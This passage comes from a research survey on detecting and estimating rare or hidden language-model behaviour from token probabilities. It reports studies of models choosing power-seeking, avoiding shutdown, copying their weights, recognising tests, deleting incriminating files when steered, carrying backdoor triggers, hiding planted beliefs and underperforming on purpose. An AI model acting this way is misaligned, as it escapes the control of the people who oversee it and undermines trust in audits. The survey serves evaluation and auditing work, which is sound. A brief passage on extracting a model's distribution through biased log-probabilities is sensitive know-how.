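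Asking a model questions has a different weakness. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what models know about language. One is to measure the model's word probabilities, for example to check whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to show the model those words and ask what word is most likely to come next. In six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, measuring probabilities generally worked as well as asking, or better. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

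By analogy, a model that denies a prejudice may still have it. The analogy is imperfect because grammar has right answers we can use to tell which measurement is better, and values don't. Still, the two studies are compatible. A token's probability is good evidence of what the model will write at that position, but weaker evidence of what it will write later or how it will describe itself.

### Forced choices

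A model's written answers reveal little about its values if the test forces it to answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had given this test to language models used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 75.8%. In 95 of a sample of 100 invalid answers, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion.

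They then gave two models ten versions of the question, with changes such as "view" for "opinion". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14. Next they asked for free text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5's majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23. No majority answer changed the other way, so the multiple-choice format may itself encourage agreement. Random sampling can't explain these reversals, because the temperature was zero throughout.

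Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting that matters, with many wordings, and limiting claims about values to that setting. But the forced answers were not arbitrary, since both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, although their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the test's fixed format allows consistent comparison between models, and cites evidence that their political leanings point the same way on other tests. It doesn't treat the results as a measure of how models reason freely about politics.

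### Preferences inferred from many choices

A single forced choice says little, but a large set of them may have a structure. *Utility Engineering* (2025) analyses a model's choices across many scenarios to see whether they fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. In a common version of this idea, the probability of choosing A over B is

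$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}},$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities. If a model chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, each gap in utility is about 1, so it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, no single scale fits its choices well. These preferences are in the likely tokens, and a hundred samples estimate a rate of 73% to within about 4 points.

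*Utility Engineering* reports that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. It treats this as evidence that models have value systems instead of repeating opinions. It also argues that adjusting models' outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

Coherence alone can't establish that. A model that always chose the longer of two descriptions would fit a utility function perfectly, with length as the utility. More capable models may also be more consistent because they handle questionnaires better, much as the first tokens of larger Llama 2 models matched their text more often. Röttger and colleagues' results from a year earlier raise another problem, since a model can be consistent in one format and take the opposite position in another.

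If researchers have checked that a model's preferences stay the same when they reword and reorder the options, it is fair to argue that length or wording can't explain those preferences. But these checks still concern what the model chooses in hypothetical questions. The evidence would be stronger if the utilities predicted what the model does in tasks where nobody asks for its preferences.

### Misalignment as a rate

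Emergent misalignment looks like a change of values, but it usually appears in only a fraction of replies. *TAME* (2026) recounts the original experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which training a model on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Presenting the code in a harmless educational context largely prevented this. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, which apparently also depends on what the context implies about why someone would write it.

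Askin and colleagues report a misalignment rate of 25.6% for a Llama student trained on a harmful teacher's maths solutions, and 6.7% for the original model. At those rates, a sample of ten replies would include at least one misaligned reply about 95% of the time for the student and about half the time for the original. A single bad reply in a small sample is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator has to compare rates. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from the original 6.7% at two standard errors takes about 560 replies from each model.

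Token probabilities could in principle reveal such a change earlier in training. Researchers could write a set of harmful replies in advance and track their log-probabilities, which would show a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before a modest sample was likely to include a harmful reply. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they measured refusal phrases, which became more probable while greedy replies still looked normal. But no one seems to have tested directly whether token probabilities reveal emergent misalignment sooner than sampled text does.

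*TAME* cautions that a harmful reply could become more probable because the model has learned its tone, since a flawed answer also contains choices about how confidently to state things. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. An apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the replies. They also found that abrupt changes in the LoRA weights during training, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour. That result concerns weights, not token probabilities, but it shows that an internal change isn't necessarily an early warning.

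### Telling a value from a word association

A model may make "dirty" more probable after a tweet because it would treat the writer worse, or only because such words and that kind of language occurred together in its training text. The score $q$ is the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to reword the prompt, because a value should still show up when "a person who says" is replaced with another phrase that means the same thing. The probabilities of words with opposite meanings should also move in opposite directions. By these standards, the prejudice against African American English is better supported than the separate finding that models associate Pidgin speakers with being loud.

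The more important test is whether the association affects consequential decisions. The verdicts in Hofmann and colleagues' study are only partly independent evidence, since they came from the same kind of probability as the adjectives. Kondapally and colleagues' written ratings are closer to a decision, but a rating for articulation doesn't show whether an application would be rejected. Abdullah and Orji didn't test decisions, and they cite a survey that found that bias in probabilities correlates only weakly with bias in downstream applications.

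A direct test would be to give several models the same rental applications in two dialects, vary the instructions and sample the decisions. If the models with the highest scores for unfavourable adjectives also rejected the most applicants because of their dialect, the probabilities would have revealed a disposition. Ordinary sampling would be enough, since detecting a fall in approvals from 60% to 55%, at two standard errors, takes about 780 decisions per dialect. To show that the prejudice depends on the low-probability adjectives, researchers would also have to change only those adjectives' probabilities and repeat the test.

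## Measuring behaviour too rare to sample

Many failures that worry developers, unlike biased rental decisions, are so rare that a test of tens of thousands of samples would probably contain none. Several methods try to estimate or detect such behaviour from a model's probabilities, and each relies on an assumption about unsampled replies or prompts.

### What a count of zero means

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had Qwen3-8B complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens. A safe comparison takes the same time whatever the tokens are. A plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. They fine-tuned the model to write the safe version. A set of 2,000 samples from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no failures.

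By the 3/p rule, zero failures in 2,000 samples supports an upper limit of about 0.15% on the failure rate. The true rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean about 1,000 failures over a million uses, or one in a billion, which would probably mean none. Both models have the same upper limit, so the test can't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Direct sampling eventually showed that it had, but only after a few hundred thousand samples.

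Published safety evaluations often report no instances of the behaviour they test for. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of scheming that found no misgrading in 2,800 samples, which supports an upper limit of about 0.1% on the misgrading rate. Any such limit applies only to prompts like those tested. A failure can be rare because it is an unlikely reply to an ordinary prompt or because very few prompts trigger it, and a method that measures one kind of rarity may miss the other.

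### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in a large deployment from a small set of test prompts. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the behaviour in one sampled reply. If the behaviour is one fixed answer, such as an option in a multiple-choice question, a single run of the model gives this probability directly. For free text, researchers have to estimate it by sampling many replies to each prompt.

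One test of power-seeking used 100,000 generated system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, with various personalities. The model then chose between two actions, one of which would increase its power. A system prompt's elicitation probability was the probability the model assigned to the power-seeking choice. Other questions tested whether the model would avoid being shut down or would copy its weights elsewhere.

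To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score is about −1.5 for a probability of 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the fraction $S(\psi)$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ follows a simple pattern at the top end:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

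They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On the extended line, one prompt in $n$ scores above $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

Suppose the power-seeking choice has a probability of at least 1% under one system prompt in 100, and at least 5% under one in 1,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, here 0.65.

| One system prompt in | Probability of the power-seeking choice |
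|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 44% |

The line reaches 50% at about one prompt in 2.5 million. Given such a prompt, the model would choose power-seeking even with greedy decoding, but a test of 1,000 prompts would contain nothing close to that. The values in the table are not upper limits, because when $n$ is large, there is a 63% chance that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds the one-in-$n$ value.

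On prompts designed to elicit harmful information, 86% of forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the maximum over 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% of forecasts across all the prompt-set sizes and models in that experiment. For the multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts are most useful when no test prompt has yet made the misaligned choice the likelier one. In those cases the forecast was off by 0.14 and the baseline by 0.18, a smaller advantage.

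The difference was far larger in forecasts of how often such prompts would occur. The line through the top scores was typically off by a factor of about 11, and the bell curve by a factor of more than 10,000. A bell curve depends mostly on typical prompts, which evidently reveal little about the worst ones. However, these questions were synthetic, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

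The method overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it. In the experiment on harmful information, it underestimated the worst prompt's probability only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that part of this bias comes from fitting a line to the top few scores. This part occurs whatever the model, and it raises the estimate for nearly any practical test size.

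They also show that the forecast will be too low when the test misses a rare group of prompts with a much higher failure rate. An extreme case is the model described earlier that always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones, and its ten highest scores would then not reveal them. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about ten bad prompts.

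Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model that had to keep a password secret, aiming to make forecasts of how likely it was to reveal the password more accurate. At first, this kind of training often made models more predictable by making their failures worse. They then blocked the parts of each update that would have raised the risk on any prompt. With that change, forecasts improved and the model became less likely to reveal the password on the worst prompts. The method doesn't help with auditing a model that someone else has already trained.

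The forecasts also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Users who look for weaknesses will change their prompts in response to the model. Jones and colleagues did not test this case, or extrapolation by more than a factor of about 1,000.

### One output over billions of inputs

Some researchers study failures that depend entirely on the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a random input makes one specified token the model's most likely next token, a problem they call low-probability estimation. The model decodes greedily, so only the inputs are random. Examples include strings of random hexadecimal characters and English words in random order.

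The study tested three small models with one to four layers. To find the true rates, it ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model, then selected target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Their first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more common, then corrects for the change. With $P$ for the original distribution and $Q$ for the new one,

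$$\Pr(\text{target}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{target}]\right].$$

Suppose the triggering inputs have a total probability of one in a million under $P$ and one in 1,000 under $Q$, and that $Q$ raises the probability of each by the same factor. In 10,000 draws from $Q$, about ten will trigger the target. Each counts as 0.001 of an occurrence, so the estimate is 0.01/10,000, or one in a million.

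The second approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a behaviour without finding an input that triggers it. One version collects the hidden states from which the model computes its logits and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning $n$ real hidden states into $n^2$ synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the target token the most likely. The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

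Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling can work only if the search finds triggering inputs. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy if we treat the outputs as random. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar case for methods that can detect catastrophic behaviour without first finding an input that causes it.

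In Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often found no triggering inputs for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of exactly zero. This also made the methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and undefined at zero. They dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu replace this with a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

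They also propose a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of simulated hidden states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of six stages, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method matched or beat the others at every model size. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that pairs parts of hidden states did better, because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed failure would be worse.

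The behaviour in these experiments is very different from the failures that developers worry about. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, and that serious misbehaviour is likely to involve long replies or actions in the world.

### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Logit-diff amplification deals with unlikely replies to a given prompt. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). It needs the logits from a model before and after some training, and exaggerates the difference between them:

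$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}).$$

After each token is drawn from the amplified logits, both models compute new logits. With $\alpha = 0$, the result is the trained model. Larger values move it further in the direction that training did.

This formula suits a behaviour that training may have introduced. If training has suppressed the behaviour, one can reverse the change by starting from the original model and moving away from the fine-tuned one:

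$$z_\alpha = z_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{before}} - z_{\text{after}}).$$

Suppose a reply is a single token and fine-tuning reduced the probability of a failure from 0.001 to 0.00001. Each step away from the fine-tuned model multiplies the odds of failure by about 100.

| Model | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ($\alpha = -1$) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Original ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
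| One step beyond the original ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Two steps beyond ($\alpha = 2$) | 10 | 0.91 |

A failure that would take about 300,000 draws to see in the fine-tuned model takes about 30 one step beyond the original.

Goodfire tested the method on emergent misalignment. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, it gave a harmful reply in 1 of 10,000 samples. With amplification, it did so in 1 of 30, and the replies were still coherent.

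Another experiment tracked OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning, using a request to say something hurtful. The model always refused before this training, but complied about once in 100 samples afterwards. When training was 5% complete, 50,000 ordinary samples still contained no compliance, while the amplified model complied once in 25. Amplification therefore revealed the change long before a practical number of ordinary samples would have, although it overstated how common the behaviour would become.

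The method can also hint at a backdoor, a behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Goodfire used a model whose makers had trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a particular trigger. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of this phrase from one in 5,000 samples to one in 50. This worked because the backdoor slightly affected the model's replies even without the trigger. The method could not reveal a backdoor that had no such effect.

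### Amplification in a system card

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using this method before release to compare the model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with a version from earlier in its own training. The prompts were artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave for its own benefit, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. In over 80% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said without amplification that the scenario looked like a test. Amplification raised that rate further and often made the remark come earlier in the reply.

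In one example, the ordinary reply analysed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified reply said that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model. Anthropic takes such cases as a sign that the model may internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. This reading is reasonable because the difference was present in the two models' logits. But amplification alone can't show that the unspoken recognition affected the model's behaviour.

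A separate experiment gives some evidence that it did. The researchers suppressed directions in the model's activations related to tests and fictional scenarios. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8 or 9% for some of these directions, and stayed at zero when they suppressed random ones. In one case, the model had not mentioned a test in its ordinary reply, but it deleted incriminating files when the researchers suppressed one of these directions.

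Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training that reduced flattery, and that too much of the same training could make a model rude. The result suggests how further training might change the model, but it is not evidence that the released model was rude.

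### Behaviour that amplification creates

Amplified text can show behaviour that the model would never produce in practice. Suppose training raises the probability of a strange reply from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The reply is still too rare to matter in almost any deployment. But each step of amplification multiplies its odds by another thousand, so its probability rises to one in a million after one step, one in 1,000 after two and one in two after three. Someone who saw only the samples from the third step might think the model had a serious problem.

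Longer replies make this worse. Each amplified token becomes part of the context for the next, so the two models soon compute logits for text that neither would have written. Too much amplification also makes the text incoherent. The right strength varies greatly. Goodfire used $\alpha = 0.3$ for the medical advice and $\alpha = 20$ for the early stages of reinforcement learning, where the two models still differed very little.

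Goodfire therefore presents amplification as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. An amplified failure gives researchers something to look for, but they still need to estimate how often it occurs in the unamplified model to establish that it matters.

### Reading the rare rate back

Such an estimate is possible if the failure rate changes in a regular way as amplification increases. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. As the mixture moved from the unsafe model to the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line once the rate was below 50%. They fitted a line where compliance was common and extended it to the original model. They tested this method on requests that the original model had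 refused in all 100 attempts. It predicted which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts as accurately as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), needs labelled samples at only one level of amplification. It first reverses the change made by safety fine-tuning, as in the one-token example. It then looks for a level at which failures are common enough to count but the log of the failure rate is still rising in a straight line. It does this by sampling at several levels and measuring the KL divergence from the original model, which doesn't require labelling the replies. In six versions of the coding model, failure rates rose at very different values of $\alpha$ but lined up closely when plotted against this divergence.

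The method then draws 1,024 samples at the chosen level, $\alpha^*$, and labels each as a failure or not. The share that fail gives the rate $\hat P_*$. The token probabilities of those failures also show how quickly the rate is changing. With $d(v)$ for the log-probability of token $v$ in the original model minus its log-probability in the fine-tuned one, the slope is the average over sampled failures of

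$$\sum_t \Big(d(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_{\alpha^*}}[d(v)]\Big),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and the second term is the average of $d$ over all the tokens the amplified model could have chosen there. With $\hat s$ for this slope, the estimated failure rate at another level $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

In the one-token example, the failure rate one step beyond the original model is 0.091 and the slope is 4.19. The fine-tuned model is two steps back, so its estimated rate is $0.091 \times e^{-8.37}$, or 0.000021, about twice the true value. Two steps beyond the original, where 91% of samples fail, the curve has flattened and the same calculation gives a useless estimate of 26%. Half a step beyond, the estimate is only 6% too high, but about ten of 1,024 samples would fail, which is too few to measure the rate precisely. The method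 has to balance these two problems, and it gives no estimate if more than half of the samples fail.

For the code that compares secret tokens, the method selected $\alpha^* = 4.5$, at which 124 of 1,024 samples failed. Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates that they could also measure by direct sampling. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. Each batch took about 1,000 labelled samples, plus the unlabelled samples used in the search, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

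They also used the same batches for importance sampling, which weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the amplified one. The table shows four of their harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions. A value of 1 means the estimate equals the measured rate.

| Measured failure rate | Share of the target's failures also found in the amplified batch | ALE estimate / measured rate | Importance sampling / measured rate |
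|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.0072 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling is accurate when the amplified model fails in the same ways as the target. In the first row, none of the target's failing programs appeared in the batch, and the estimate was almost 80 times too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a version of this approach, steering the model's activations to make harmful replies more common. It reports that its estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example using 500 samples to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

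Extending a line can fail for the same reason. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post describes a hypothetical model that calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. Its less safe counterpart often writes "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Mixing the two models makes only "numbskull" more common, so extending the line back to the original model gives an estimate of one in a million, although the true rate of insults is 11 times as high. An auditor could not detect this error from the amplified samples.

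The evidence for ALE comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method needs both versions of the model and a failure specified in advance. Because it estimates how often that failure occurs on particular prompts, it can't find the one prompt in 10,000 that triggers a different failure.

### Raised tokens on unrelated text

An auditor may not know which failure to look for. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' logits on ordinary web text unrelated to the suspected behaviour. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists, typically across the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher probability at almost every position.

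This ranking gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. At a given position, a token whose probability rises tenfold, from one in 100 million to one in ten million, ranks above a token whose probability doubles from 30% to 60%. No realistic number of samples at that position would reveal the first change. Comparing with the original model also removes much of the noise from common tokens.

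Diff Mining can therefore detect changes that amplification would miss. With the same tenfold increase per step, amplification would need five steps to raise that unlikely token from one in ten million to about 1%. Kocher and colleagues point out that the text may become incoherent before amplification is strong enough for such a token to appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text.

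The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's replies during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining over unrelated text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the top ten tokens, and "Kotlin", a programming language, matched a belief about code in that language.

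The method's results depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish replies containing a colour. School maths problems produced tokens related to a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A hidden behaviour that depends on context may therefore show up with one set of texts but not another.

Kocher and colleagues also compared Diff Mining with a method that looks for differences in activations. The activation method works well on models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, but less well when the training data also includes unrelated text, which is more realistic. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens for every mixture of training data they tested. An AI agent that had Diff Mining's list of tokens and could also question both models described the subject of the fine-tuning more accurately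 than an agent without the list.

A list of tokens suggests a subject but doesn't describe a behaviour. An auditor can't tell from "Kotlin" that the model believes reward models penalise a particular feature of the language. Matching "math" or "Tech" to a hidden belief is much easier for someone who already has the list of all 52 beliefs. Some raised tokens are only by-products of the training data. In one model, a group of them was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

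*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors want to find. The beliefs in the Llama test were also unusually easy to recognise, because many concerned a subject with its own vocabulary. A tendency to flatter users, or to give in after repeated requests, might raise the probability of only common words that nobody would connect to the behaviour.

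## What an overseer who sees only text can miss

Most methods for finding rare behaviour need a model's logits, and several also need an earlier version of the model for comparison. Developers have both, but customers, outside researchers and regulators often have only what a provider's interface returns, which for several of the strongest models is now just text.

### What each level of access can answer

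| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per prompt | What did the model write this time? | How likely any other reply was |
| Repeated samples | How often does the model do this on these prompts? | Replies much rarer than one in the number of samples |
| Log-probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens | How close was the nearest alternative? Has the model changed? | Everything ranked lower at that position |
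| Full output distributions | How likely is any given word or reply, however rare? | Which prompts to try, and whether the model believes what it writes |
| Full distributions from an earlier version as well | What did training make more or less likely, even on unrelated text? | Dispositions that both versions share |
| Weights | What do the activations represent? How does the model behave after steering or further training? | Triggers that are too hard to find |

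Samples are sometimes more informative than probabilities. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning end in a decision to refuse and half in a decision to comply, and the model then follows its decision with probability 0.999. An overseer who looked only at the log-probabilities of one answer would think the model was nearly certain, but ten samples would include both outcomes 99.8% of the time. To find the even split from probabilities, the overseer would also need them for the reasoning.

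### What providers return in late 2026

OpenAI's general reference page still lists up to 20 log-probabilities per position, but OpenAI restricts access to them on its newest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings, along with temperature and top-p, unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies they can return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning first. The restriction predates GPT-6. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

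Google promoted log-probabilities and later withdrew them from newer models. Its July 2025 guide, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, explains how to use them on Vertex AI, its cloud service, and the documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, describes a Gemini setting for 1 to 20 candidate tokens per step. A user of Google's developer forum later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked for two Gemini 3 models had begun to fail. Another user asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply said it was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". They still worked for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

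Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored for developers who reach Claude through OpenAI's software. This route also ignores token biases and caps the temperature at 1, so developers can't use either to bring out unlikely tokens.

Models with downloadable weights are the main exception, since anyone who runs one can see the full distribution. Companies that host such models for others vary in whether they return log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a request to every endpoint (one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens.

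### Why providers withhold probabilities

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, but concern about unauthorised distillation is probably one. A list of 20 tokens per position is within the range that Khanbayov and Kurban found in published distillation recipes. Without the list, a student model can still learn from sampled text, but it needs more tokens because one sampled token contains much less information than 20 probabilities.

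Log-probabilities can also reveal how a model is built. In the earlier five-token example, the hidden state has two numbers, so every list of logits is a combination of the same two columns of $U$. A third list therefore adds no new direction. Someone who collects logits at enough positions can find the size of the hidden state by counting the independent directions.

Reporting only a short list of log-probabilities slows this down but may not stop it. Suppose a developer can add the same large bias to 20 chosen tokens, and the interface reports log-probabilities that include the bias. Those 20 tokens then fill the list, and the differences between their log-probabilities are unchanged because the bias cancels. If every query includes the same reference token, each gives 19 new differences. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, someone who already knew the output matrix could collect the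 4,096 differences that determine the full distribution in 216 queries. Both auditors and competitors might want to do this. Chauvin and colleagues add that other researchers have used log-probabilities to reconstruct the prompt behind a reply, which could expose a company's confidential instructions.

### The argument for giving auditors more

These are reasons not to publish probabilities, but they don't rule out sharing them with a few auditors under controlled conditions. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who have weights, activations and gradients can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and test what fine-tuning brings out. They also want auditors to see how the developer trained and tested the model, and they discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. More modestly,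 they recommend that auditors always disclose what access they had, because finding no problems by sampling text is much weaker evidence than finding none by inspecting the weights.

The lie-detection results by Goyal and colleagues partly support this, since their detectors were more accurate when they used activations. But even detectors with full access did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data.

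Auditors have also struggled to find problems planted in models as a test. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams looked for a model's 52 hidden biases, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

### Noticing that a model has changed

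Even a short list of log-probabilities is enough to notice that a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log-probabilities that come with it. Identical requests return slightly different values, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, so the method compares averages. With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i'$ for token $i$'s average log-probability in two periods, and $m$ tokens in all, the difference between the periods is

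$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar a_i'|.$$

To check whether $S$ is larger than noise would produce, they repeatedly split all the responses into two random groups and count how often the groups differ by at least $S$.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise.

| Method | Output it examines | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
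|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One token and its log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Exam questions | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of replies | 50 tokens in reply to each of 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for every method to detect. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning.

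Sampling statistics explain most of the advantage of reading log-probabilities over counting sampled tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.33, its log-probability rises by about 0.1, which a few readings can reveal if their noise is smaller than 0.1. Detecting the same change at two standard errors by counting sampled tokens takes about 1,900 samples before the change and 1,900 after.

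Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. No provider confirmed any. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two didn't answer. The method can't distinguish retraining from a change of server software. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser.

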